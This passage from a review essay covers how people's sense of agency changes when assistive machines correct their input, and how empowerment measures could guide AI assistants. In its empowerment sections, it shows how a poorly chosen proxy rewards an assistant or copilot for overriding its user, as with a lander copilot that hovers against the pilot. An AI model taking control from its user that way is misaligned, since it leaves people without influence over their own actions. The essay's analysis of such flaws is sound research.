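Davis and colleagues explain the contrast with the screen experiments much as cue integration would. They argue that people rely on success to judge their agency when delays or other disturbances obscure the effect of their own actions, but that a cable pulling on the shoulder makes that effect clear. Their participants also had a strong sense of agency without help, which left little room for improvement.

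This explanation combines several differences between the experiments, which the table separates.

| Experiment | Control without help | Did people know about the help? | Could they feel it physically? | Felt control with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Direct | Yes | Apparently not | Lower |
| Gripper | Direct | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Finger stimulation | Direct | Yes | Yes | Lower |
| Braking | Direct | No | No | No significant difference |
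| Dot steering with long delays (2015) | Delayed | No | No | Higher |
| Tracking with 33% of the error removed (2021) | Difficult task | No | No | Higher |

Physical feedback cannot be necessary for people to feel less in control. The robot arm's users seem to have felt no force through the joystick, yet they reported less control from watching the arm go somewhere they had not steered it. In each of the first three experiments, people could notice the machine's contribution in some way and had little trouble controlling the device without it.

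The braking study helps to separate these two factors. Its drivers had good control of the car and did not know about the help, and their ratings did not change significantly. This suggests that hiding the help can prevent a loss of felt control, but that felt control increases only when it was poor to begin with. In the experiment by Inoue and colleagues, help that people knew about still raised felt control, which fits this idea. A person with a lagging cursor may know about the help and still be unable to tell which movements it changed, while the user of the gripper feels each intervention as it happens.

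The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in their questions, participants and kind of help. The gripper and the muscle stimulator could complete the action before the person began it, whereas the program in the dot task only ignored commands the person had already given. People may lose more of their sense of agency when a machine acts before they do than when it corrects them.

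The prosthesis emulator could test these explanations in a single task. Experimenters could switch off the pull on the cable, so that people only saw the gripper close, or delay the gripper's response to the shoulder, which would make unaided control poor. If Davis and colleagues are right, the same automatic grip should then reduce the sense of agency less, and if the delay is long enough, it should make people feel more in control. The answer matters most for people who use a prosthesis every day, whose unaided control may be much worse than that of the volunteers in these experiments.

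## Which level of assistance users choose and prefer

Studies with disabled people have found no consistent preference for more or less help from a robot. Researchers have mostly asked participants how satisfied they were, or let them choose the amount of help, without measuring their sense of agency. The experiments that did measure it mostly tested people without impairments. Collier and colleagues warn that their results cannot be applied directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

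### Three weeks with a robot arm

*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, a 2010 conference paper by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, describes a trial with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. In weekly sessions over three weeks, they used a robot arm to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Most of the participants could not grasp any of the objects by themselves.

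Each person used one of two modes, assigned at random. In the manual mode, people controlled the position and angle of the gripper with separate commands. In the automatic mode, they clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to it and grasped it.

The automatic group worked faster and gave fewer commands. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), a later article on the trial, reports, however, that the two groups took about equally long by the end of the three weeks. The manual group had become much quicker with practice, but their mode still took significantly more effort.

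After the last session, participants filled in a questionnaire about how the robot affected them, which gave scores from −3 to +3.

| Average score | Manual group | Automatic group |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| All three | 2.19 | 2.00 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the manual group was more satisfied, but they report no significance test for the 0.19-point difference. If each group had five people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to +1.0, so satisfaction could have been higher in either mode. The trial also can't show which mode people preferred, because nobody used both.

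The exit interviews relate more closely to the sense of agency. Participants thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, but they also said they found it satisfying to be in charge in the manual mode.

People who needed more clicks were less satisfied, and this relationship was strong in the automatic group (r = −0.90) but weak in the manual group (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues infer that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. This is plausible because someone who has to click again has just watched the robot fail, while someone steering by hand may treat the extra commands as practice. But the groups were so small that one person could have produced much of the difference between the two correlations.

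### Being fed by a robot

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested a robot arm that picked up pieces of fruit with a fork and brought them to the user's mouth. Ten people with mobility impairments, most of them paralysed by spinal cord injuries, tried it in the laboratory.

In the version with the least autonomy, the user chose the angle at which the fork speared the fruit, when the arm approached, and the angle at which it presented the bite. In three other versions, the robot made one of these choices and left the other two to the user. Participants tried each of those three versions once without an error and once with a deliberate error, from which the robot recovered.

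After each trial, participants rated their control over the meal, the effort compared with a fully automatic version they had tried earlier, and their willingness to use the robot daily. None of these ratings differed significantly between the levels of autonomy, but on average, participants reported more control with the least autonomous version than with the versions that made errors. They also leaned toward it for daily use, although it took more effort than full automation.

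Collier and colleagues cite this study as showing that participants tended to prefer greater control even though it required more effort. The study had only ten participants and found no significant differences, so it is only weak evidence of such a preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also showed videos of the robot to eight other people online and again found no significant differences.

The design also favoured the user's choices, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that any option the user picked would succeed and only the automatic choices ever failed. A preference for choosing could therefore have been due to the fork's higher success rate. One participant thought automation was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed after a failure.

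Even in the least autonomous version, the robot found the fruit and planned and carried out every movement. The study's results therefore concern who makes a few decisions during a meal, and cannot show whether anyone would rather steer the arm themselves. One participant, who had access to a robot arm without any automation, estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to steer one piece of fruit to his mouth. Trials in the study took 1.5 minutes on average.

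The six people with the most severe limitations rated their control over the meal significantly higher than the other four did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expected more of the robot. If so, how much control people feel depends partly on what they can do without the machine, and experiments with unimpaired volunteers cannot measure that effect.

Several participants valued the robot because it made them less dependent on other people. After being fed by the fully automatic version, one said, "There is a remarkable amount of independence with this". Another liked the idea of eating quietly with nobody around. A third wanted to give a single command, control the robot's speed, and leave every other decision to the robot. Such users may accept less control over the arm because it lets them choose when and with whom they eat.

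### Tuning one's own assistance

*Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) let people adjust the help they received. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, used a joystick to steer a robot arm toward objects on a table. The robot blended its own command with theirs, using an arbitration weight that depended on its confidence about which object the person wanted. Confidence was higher when the two commands agreed and when the gripper was close to the object.

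Three settings determined how confidence became assistance. Below a confidence of θ₁, the robot did not help. Above θ₂, it gave the maximum help, θ₃. In between, the help rose in a straight line:

α = θ₃ × (c − θ₁) ÷ (θ₂ − θ₁)

For example, with θ₁ = 0.2, θ₂ = 0.7 and θ₃ = 0.8, a confidence of 0.45 gives α = 0.4. Raising θ₃ increases the robot's maximum share of control, while lowering θ₁ makes it step in at lower confidence.

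Participants first tried the arm without help and with minimum, medium and maximum help. They then asked an operator for "more" or "less" until they were satisfied. Everyone did this for two tasks, reaching to grasp and reaching to scoop, for a total of 34 rounds of tuning.

In 7 rounds, people were at least one standard error slower with the setting they chose than with maximum help. In 14 rounds, they switched more often between the joystick's modes, each of which controls different movements of the arm. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that people were not always trying to minimise time or effort, since they knew the maximum setting and could have kept it.

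The 7 slower rounds are weak evidence for this conclusion. Each average came from only three attempts, so even if the two settings were equally fast in every round, a gap that large would appear by chance in about six of the 34 rounds. People may also have chosen a setting they wrongly believed to be as fast as the maximum.

The changes between the two tasks are more informative. When they tuned the robot a second time, the uninjured participants reduced the help and performed worse, while the four with spinal cord injuries increased it and became faster, with fewer mode switches. So in this study, it was mainly the unimpaired participants who gave up performance for more control. A sample of four is too small to generalise from, but the result shows the risk of using unimpaired volunteers to decide how much help disabled people want.

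At the end of the session, participants rated their own contribution to the task at 5.5 out of 7 on average and the robot's at 5.1. These ratings covered the whole session, so they cannot show whether people chose the settings in which they felt most in control.

### Whether a stronger sense of agency improves the experience

Designers who try to preserve the sense of agency often assume that users will like the result better. Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Sense of Agency and User Experience* by having people tap their own forearm, tap a touchpad or press a key. None of these input methods involved correction.

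The first experiment measured binding with a Libet clock in 21 people. Binding averaged 96 ms for the forearm, significantly more than the 54 ms for the key or the 41 ms for the touchpad. Coyle and colleagues had found the same difference between the forearm and a key, but did not test a touchpad. In the second experiment, 42 people used each input for three minutes to shoot at passing targets in a game, then answered questionnaires.

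| Measure | Forearm compared with touchpad | Forearm compared with key |
|---|---|---|
| Binding (first experiment) | Stronger | Stronger |
| Feeling in control of the movements | Higher | No significant difference |
| Degree of control | Higher | Lower |
| Feeling that the tap or press fired the shot | Higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling that the device was part of the body | Higher | Higher |
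| Appeal (for example, creative or stylish) | Higher | Higher |
| Practicality (for example, simple or predictable) | No significant difference | Lower |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | Lower |
| Meeting the user's requirements | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Mental demand | Higher | Higher |
| Effort | Lower | Higher |
| Perceived length of the game | No significant difference | No significant difference |
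| Targets hit | No significant difference | Lower |

Bergström and colleagues conclude that binding and felt control are linked when people perform equally well, as they did with the forearm and the touchpad, and that differences in performance can hide the link. People hit 96% of the targets with the key and 92% with the forearm, which may have raised their ratings of control for the key. But hit rate correlated only weakly with degree of control (r = 0.22).

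In a separate test, people reacted about 60 ms more slowly with the touchpad than with the forearm, which could have lowered ratings of control for the touchpad without any difference in binding. The two experiments also measured binding and the feeling of control separately, so they cannot show whether the people with the strongest binding felt the most control.

Answers to the question about degree of control fit the proposed link especially badly. People rated the key highest, then the forearm, then the touchpad, but binding did not differ significantly between the key and the touchpad.

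People found the device with stronger binding more appealing but not easier to use. Bergström and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may explain the appeal. They didn't ask people which input they would choose, and someone could find tapping their arm more creative but still want a key for daily work.

### Preferring control and feeling it

Preferring control means wanting the outcome to depend on one's own decisions, which is different from feeling in control. A nervous driver may feel fully in control of a car and still prefer to take a taxi, while someone learning the violin may feel little control over the sound and still refuse help. The level of assistance people choose is therefore only indirect evidence about their sense of agency.

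Effort or fatigue alone can lead someone to choose automation. A person who steers the arm at breakfast may let the machine do it in the evening, even if steering feels the same. When Collier and colleagues let people set the level of assistance with a dial, more chose nearly full automation than no automation, even though they had felt little control with it.

People also refuse help for other reasons. Someone who doesn't trust a robot near their face may insist on giving every command, even if they feel little control. Reliability could explain why participants in the feeding study leaned toward less autonomy. Wanting to practise a skill could explain why uninjured people reduced the help in their second round of tuning. It may also have contributed to satisfaction in the three-week trial's manual group, who could see themselves improving.

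Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023), in *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots*, note that people who have lost more of the arm are more likely to prefer a passive prosthesis, although they have more function to replace. They attribute this largely to the difficulty of controlling motorised prostheses through electrical signals from the muscles. If they are right, the preference may not reflect a dislike of machine assistance, and correction that made a motorised arm follow its user's intentions might make it more attractive to people who now reject it.

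To test whether people choose a setting *because* it gives them a sense of agency, an experimenter could offer the same person several settings that take equal effort and succeed equally often. After using each one, the person would rate how much control they felt. They would then choose a setting. If people usually chose the setting they had rated highest, the other explanations would be less likely.

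*Too Much or Too Little Control?*, by Elettari and Wykowska, describes an experiment that links agency to choice more directly than the robot studies do. Participants memorise a string of letters, then move a cursor to each letter in turn while the program distorts the cursor's path by varying amounts. Before each trial, they accept or refuse the task, knowing how many letters it involves and how much control they will have. Elettari and Wykowska predict that people will be most willing to take on hard tasks at a medium level of control, but they were still collecting data when they wrote their abstract. A distorted cursor also takes more effort to steer, so people could be refusing because of the extra work rather than a weaker sense of agency.

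No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have measured the sense of agency in people with tremor, paralysis or limb loss while varying how much a machine corrected their input. Part of the difficulty, according to Guptasarma and Kennedy, is that binding experiments require simple actions such as key presses, and researchers cannot easily adapt them to long tasks with a robot arm. Ratings are much easier to add, and the four statements that Collier and colleagues used would have fitted into any of the studies with disabled users.

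## What an empowerment estimate counts when a machine corrects the input

To leave people in control, some researchers have the machine estimate empowerment while it works, instead of asking users how much control they feel. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a motive for artificial agents with no particular task. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available.

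### The definition

Suppose a person takes an action A and later makes an observation O. Entropy measures how uncertain the observation is beforehand:

H(O) = sum over all outcomes of p(o) × log₂(1 ÷ p(o))

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(O | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Subtracting it gives the mutual information between action and observation:

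I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

Mutual information is high when different actions lead to different results and each action has a predictable result. It also depends on how often the person takes each action. Someone who always does the same thing generates none, even if another action would have led somewhere else. Empowerment is therefore the value for whichever distribution of actions, p(a), makes the mutual information largest:

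empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; O)

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity because it is also the highest rate at which a noisy telephone line can carry messages reliably. It describes what a person *could* bring about, regardless of what they want or do.

In the original definition, O is what the agent's own sensors register, so influence that the agent cannot perceive adds nothing to empowerment. If a system carries out every command correctly but the person can't tell two of the four targets apart, the person's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, instead of 2. Most assistance methods use the state of the world in place of the person's observations, so they also count influence that the person can't perceive.

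### An example with four targets

A person aims at one of four targets. Without help, they hit the intended one with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. All four aims are equally reliable, so the mutual information is largest when the person aims at each target equally often. H(O) is then 2 bits. Knowing the aim leaves an uncertainty of 0.7 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.7) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) = 1.36 bits, which makes the person's empowerment 0.64 bits. If correction raises the probability of hitting the intended target to 0.97 and lowers each of the others to 0.01, the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.24 bits and empowerment rises to 1.76 bits.

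Now suppose the machine picks the target without using the person's input. It predicts from the time of day which target the person wants, and the person gets that target every time. Their empowerment is still 0 bits, because changing their aim would not change the result.

This might not show in recorded data. Over a day, the person's aim and the target hit would agree every time, because both depend on what the person wants at that hour. If all four targets were equally common, an analyst who computed the mutual information between aim and target from the log would get 2 bits. Salge and colleagues avoid this error by defining empowerment causally, from the outcomes that follow when someone intervenes to set the action.

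These figures use the true probabilities. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call the result objective empowerment. They define subjective empowerment by the same formula, using the probabilities the agent believes. The table also includes one person who underestimates the corrected system and another who wrongly thinks the machine obeys them.

| Case | Task success | Objective empowerment (bits) | Subjective empowerment (bits) |
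|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, accurate beliefs | 70% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correction, accurate beliefs | 97% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Correction, but the person believes it obeys with probability 0.4 and hits each other target with 0.2 | 97% | 1.76 | 0.08 |
| Machine picks the right target without using the input, accurate beliefs | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but the person believes it obeys with probability 0.97 | 100% | 0 | 1.76 |

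The last row resembles the placebo buttons at pedestrian crossings. Success is highest where the person has no influence, so a designer cannot use success to measure either kind of empowerment.

Wilson and colleagues illustrate the role of knowledge with an artificial agent in a small maze. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm holds cheese, the other gives a shock, and the cue shows which is which. Before the agent has seen the cue, going left and going right each lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as one option. Visiting the cue is the second option, so empowerment is 1 bit. After the agent has seen the cue, all three actions have distinct results, and empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the agent enters an arm instead of visiting the cue, it stays there whatever it does, and its empowerment drops to 0.

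The cue helps the agent better predict what its moves will do, but gives it no new moves. An explanation of how a correcting cursor works might help a person in the same way. But Wilson and colleagues gave their agent accurate beliefs about how the maze works, so its subjective and objective empowerment were always equal, and their example doesn't cover the mistaken beliefs in the table above.

### Aim, input and corrected command

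In the example, the person's action is their aim, meaning the target they are trying to hit. The machine receives only a movement of the mouse or joystick, and it passes on a corrected command. A programmer could treat the aim, the movement or the corrected command as "the action", with very different results. The next table assumes that the cursor follows commands exactly and that the correction depends only on the registered movement, with no randomness.

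| What counts as the person's action | No correction | Correction | Machine ignores the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target they aim at | 0.64 bits | 1.76 bits | 0 bits |
| The movement the device registers | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The corrected command | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

An empowerment estimate that uses the corrected command counts the machine's precision as the person's. The corrected command always determines which target the cursor hits, so the estimate is 2 bits even when the machine chose the target. A machine that maximised this estimate could take over completely without lowering it.

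An empowerment estimate based on the registered movement shows the machine's takeover but not the benefit of removing a tremor, because the tremor is already part of the movement when the device registers it. The maximum in the formula also covers every movement the device could register, including steady ones that this person cannot make. The disagreement angle has a similar fault.

Only the aim gives sensible results in all three columns, but using it requires knowing what the person was aiming at. In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign a random target on each trial, which also prevents the machine from predicting the aim from the time of day. At home nobody assigns targets, and the machine can only infer the aim from the movement it is supposed to correct.

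Correction also can't add information about the aim that the machine never received. To raise empowerment from 0.64 to 1.76 bits, the movement must carry at least 1.76 bits about the aim. It can do so if, for example, the hand sets off in the right direction and only the end of the movement is unreliable. If the movement carries less, the machine needs another signal from the person, such as their gaze. Without one, the machine could still succeed more often by favoring the target the person usually wants, but the more it relies on that habit, the less the person's current aim affects the outcome.

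The estimate also depends on which outcome is chosen. When α was 1 for Collier and colleagues' robot arm, people's empowerment over the direction of movement was 0, but their empowerment over the arm's position at a given moment was greater than 0, because they could still start and stop the arm.

### A copilot for a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to train assistants for people whose goals the assistant does not know. They trained the assistants by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward:

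reward = ordinary reward + c × estimated empowerment of the person

The constant c sets how much empowerment counts.

Du and colleagues first tested an assistant that maximises empowerment on a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. For comparison, another assistant tried to infer the person's goal. When it treated every square as a possible goal, it freed the person to reach the goal in 50% of trials, and in the failures it sometimes put a block on the goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded in every trial, with the person taking 4.8 steps on average. Goal inference also succeeded in every trial when it had only two candidate goals, one of them correct, and the person then took 2.6 steps on average. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the list of candidates is short and correct.

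Real users played a video game in which they fired thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Empowerment takes too long to compute in such a game, so a program instead simulated ten random trajectories from each state and measured how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied.

This spread corresponds to H(O) in the formula, without H(O | A) subtracted. In the four-target example, random aiming hits each target equally often whether the system obeys 97% of the time, 70% of the time or only by chance, so the spread is the same in all three cases, although empowerment is 1.76, 0.64 and 0 bits respectively. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes noise is low and the same everywhere.

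The random trajectories also appear to start from commands sent to the lander rather than from key presses, which the copilot might override. If so, the substitute measures how steerable the lander is, whoever is steering, and is close to the bottom row of the table of possible actions. Du and colleagues describe the empowerment of pilot and copilot as coupled because both control the same craft. They also found that when c was too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A hovering lander is easy to move in any direction, so a large bonus for steerability would reward hovering even if the pilot were trying to land.

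Before the user study, Du and colleagues tested the copilot with simulated pilots. One pilot chose a wrong action 30% of the time. It landed in 11.6% of games by itself, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with one trained on the empowerment bonus. Another pilot never pressed anything, and the copilot with the bonus still landed 9.7% of its games without any influence from the pilot.

In the user study, 20 people played 50 games with each copilot without knowing how the copilots differed. The order of the copilots varied from person to person. Participants landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a highly significant difference. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

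| Statement | Ordinary copilot | Empowerment copilot | p value | p value corrected for seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander's movement | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls from me | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot's actions made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The first statement comes closest to felt control. Its average rating rose by 1.1 points, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That correction was strict, so a real increase is plausible. Even a real increase would be hard to attribute to empowerment, because people also landed about twice as often, and success by itself raises ratings of control.

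Players' comments suggest that the empowerment copilot kept the lander steadier but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. They may therefore have felt more in control of the landing even though they controlled less of the movement. Both conditions had a copilot, so the ratings cannot show whether either copilot made players feel more in control than flying alone.

### Influence under the person's actual behaviour

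In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replace the maximum with what they call effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave.

In the four-target example with correction, suppose the person aims at a favourite target 85% of the time and at each of the others 5% of the time. Their empowerment is still 1.76 bits, but their effective empowerment is 0.70 bits. If they only ever want the favourite, their effective empowerment is 0 bits whether the machine obeys or ignores them, so an assistant that maximised effective empowerment would have no reason to keep obeying.

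To estimate effective empowerment, the program learns to predict later states both with and without the person's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the larger the assistant's reward. With correction and evenly spread aims, knowing the aim raises the predicted probability of the target reached from 0.25 to 0.97 in 97% of trials, a gain of log₂(0.97 ÷ 0.25) = 1.96 bits. In the 3% of trials that miss, it lowers that probability from 0.25 to 0.01, a loss of 4.64 bits. The average gain is 1.76 bits, the same as before.

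Myers and colleagues tested the method in a cooking game, using a program trained to imitate human players in place of a person. In the three kitchens they report, their assistant scored 72, 8.4 and 91, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 for one that acted at random. Du and colleagues' method did no better than random in any of them. There were no human participants, so the results don't measure felt control.

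The method needs access to the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues call one of its main limitations. A machine that corrects input has this access, but only to the registered movement, which includes any tremor. If the state includes the cursor's exact position, a cursor that copies the hand carries information about every shake, and filtering out the tremor reduces the mutual information. Taken literally, the objective could therefore penalise the steadying that the person wants. A designer could avoid this by recording only which target the cursor reaches, but that requires a list of targets, and part of the appeal of empowerment was that it didn't need one.

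*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses effective empowerment to detect harm to people other than the one being assisted. In its simulated grids, an assistant learns to increase one person's effective empowerment while a bystander pursues their own goals. The bystander counts as disempowered if their effective empowerment is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions.

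Yang and colleagues point out that a person can lose influence even though every state remains reachable, because somebody else may now decide which state comes about. Their comparison could also be applied to the user of a correcting machine. If the machine picks all the targets, the user has lost influence in the same way, and checking that every target can still be hit would not reveal the loss.

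### Influence that achieves nothing

A person can have plenty of influence over things they don't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case with four possible goals and seven switches that are irrelevant to all of them. In one setting, the machine lets the person flip switches but blocks every goal, which gives an empowerment of 9 bits over three steps. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any goal, which gives only 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the setting in which the person can't reach any goal.

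Wilson and colleagues suggest computing empowerment only over outcomes the agent has preferences about. This would remove the switches from the calculation, but the assistant would need to know what the person cares about.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also define goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and the course of events, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove that goal revelation cannot exceed empowerment, and that being able to attain one's goals guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation. They disclose that a language model drafted the paper and did the derivations, but the examples are small enough to check by hand.

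Goal revelation can be high even when people rarely get what they want. Suppose the four-target software works as before, except that it sends each aim to the next target clockwise. A person who aims at the top target now hits the target on the right 97% of the time and the top target 1% of the time. Both empowerment and goal revelation stay at 1.76 bits, because an observer who knows about the shift can still work out the aim.

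This seems to clash with a proof by Myers and colleagues that high effective empowerment guarantees that people do well on average at their goals. The proof assumes a long horizon, goals spread evenly over all possible states, and people who choose actions by their real consequences. Such a person would aim one target anticlockwise and succeed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead assume that the person continues to act as if the interface were normal. The results differ because of these assumptions about what the person knows, and mutual information is the same before and after the person learns the new mapping.

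Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability C that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Individual power combines these values:

individual power = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours a few reliable options over many uncertain ones. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. The table applies the formula to the four targets, with ζ = 2 and no discount. A person who can attain exactly one goal for certain has a power of 0 bits, and a negative value means less power than that.

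| Case | Chance of hitting each target when aiming at it | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Correction | 0.97 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| Correction, but the person gives up on half of all attempts | 0.485 | 1.76 | −0.09 |
| Correction shifted by one target | 0.01 | 1.76 | −11.29 |
| Machine always picks the same target | 1 for that target, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 |

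Unlike empowerment, individual power detects the shifted interface. But C includes goals that would be reached whatever the person did, so a machine that always picks the same target scores slightly higher than a responsive system whose user succeeds 48.5% of the time. A designer who cares about influence as well as attainment would need to check both.

### Where beliefs and experience enter

The third row of that table shows how a belief can affect individual power. If the person gives up on half of their attempts because they think the software doesn't respond to their input, their individual power falls by 2 bits, even though the software works as well as ever. This happens because Heitzig and Potham compute C from a model of how the person would actually behave, which can include the person's knowledge of the machine, expectations of others and planning ability. If the person doubted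 the software but kept trying as hard as before, their individual power would not change.

| Measure | Does it depend on the person's beliefs? | Does it depend on how much control they feel? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective empowerment | No | No |
| Subjective empowerment, as defined by Wilson and colleagues | Yes, directly | No |
| Spread of outcomes (Du and colleagues) | No | No, a survey asked about it afterwards |
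| Effective empowerment (Myers and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Only if they change behaviour | Only if it changes behaviour |
| Goal revelation (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues) | Only if they change behaviour | Only if it changes behaviour |
| Individual power (Heitzig and Potham) | Through the model of behaviour | Only if the model includes its effects |

Behaviour is an ambiguous sign of what somebody believes or feels. A person may stop aiming at a target because they no longer trust the software, are tired or no longer want the target. Effective empowerment would change in the same way in all three cases.

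According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) recognised in *First Contact* that randomly swapping the keys of an interface leaves the information shared between commands and results unchanged. They therefore added a behavioural term that depends on how consistently people issue commands, assuming that commands become noisier when an interface is unintuitive. The objective then reflects the user's difficulty, but someone with a tremor also issues noisy commands, even through an interface they understand perfectly.

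Outside this mathematical tradition, definitions of *empowerment* sometimes include true beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate. By that standard, both people with mistaken beliefs in the four-target example are partly disempowered, including the one whose cursor follows their commands 97% of the time, although their objective empowerment is the same as that of people who understand their machines.

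Subjective empowerment would be fairly easy to estimate for a real user. An experimenter could ask how many times in a hundred attempts the person expects to hit each target and where the misses would go, then put the answers into the formula. The estimate would still be different from a rating of felt control, because someone might correctly predict 97 hits and yet feel that the software, rather than their own hand, was moving the cursor.

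## Whether unfelt control should count towards empowerment

A person whose corrected cursor hits the intended target 97% of the time has an empowerment of 1.76 bits, even if they feel that the software is doing the pointing. A designer who wants to increase people's empowerment must decide whether to count all 1.76 bits. The designer could count all of a person's causal influence, count only the control the person feels, or compute empowerment from what the person believes they can do. The designer could also leave empowerment as it is and measure felt control separately.

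Whether to count unfelt control matters only when people's actual influence differs from the influence they feel, and often the two match. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites research in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

### Counting all causal control

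The argument for counting all control, felt or unfelt, is that empowerment is supposed to measure what a person can bring about, and that doesn't depend on how it feels. Most measures in use follow this reasoning. For example, the formula that Yang and colleagues use to detect disempowered bystanders has no term for what the bystander experiences.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a reason to distrust feelings as a measure of empowerment. The paper models an AI that can only give advice. Suppose a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows them turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and they never felt a loss.

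Oberman defines a person's power as the result they can guarantee whatever the adviser tells them. If a driver follows the advice on 60% of trips and finds the way perfectly on the rest, they can guarantee arriving on only 40% of trips. On the others, the adviser could send them somewhere else, even if all its advice so far has been good. This standard is stricter than empowerment, which depends on how the machine actually behaves, but neither depends on the driver's feelings.

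The main objection to counting unfelt control is that people may not use control they don't believe they have. In one form of this, called learned helplessness, people stop trying after a period in which nothing they do makes a difference, even when trying would work. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) describes an experiment with 96 students. One group heard an unpleasant noise they could stop, another heard one they couldn't stop, and a third skipped this stage. Later, the students who couldn't stop the noise reacted more slowly, failed more trials and made fewer attempts to escape than the other two groups.

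Salge, Glackin and Polani connect this research to empowerment by citing the psychologist Martin Seligman's argument that people learn to avoid states in which their actions seem to have random effects or none, and that being forced into such states can harm mental health. While the noise was inescapable, the students' empowerment over it was zero. Their objective empowerment recovered in the later trials, when they could escape, but their behaviour did not. A machine that overrides its user for months and then begins to obey could leave the user in the same position.

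The empowerment formula doesn't reflect this because it takes the maximum over everything a person could do, whether or not they will do it. Goal revelation measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that it is zero when people act the same way whatever they want. Someone who has given up on the corrected cursor could therefore have 1.76 bits of empowerment but zero goal revelation.

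Someone who counts unfelt control towards empowerment can reply that an unlocked door is a way out even for a prisoner who never tries the handle. This seems right as a description of the prisoner's options, but it is incomplete as an objective for an assistant, because telling the prisoner about the door would not increase the objective empowerment that the assistant maximises.

Learned helplessness is weaker evidence for the importance of felt control than it might seem. According to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, people became more helpless when instructions described the task as a matter of chance, and less so when they described it as a matter of skill. The paper attributes helplessness to disrupted expectations of control. So people apparently need to believe that their actions work, but they may not need to feel that they caused the results themselves.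 When people could set how much Collier and colleagues' robot arm helped them, they used near-full automation in about a fifth of trials, although they had reported little control at that level.

### Counting only felt control

Someone could argue that control is valuable because of what it means to the person who has it, and that it means nothing to a person who doesn't experience it as theirs. On this view, a designer should not count unfelt control towards empowerment.

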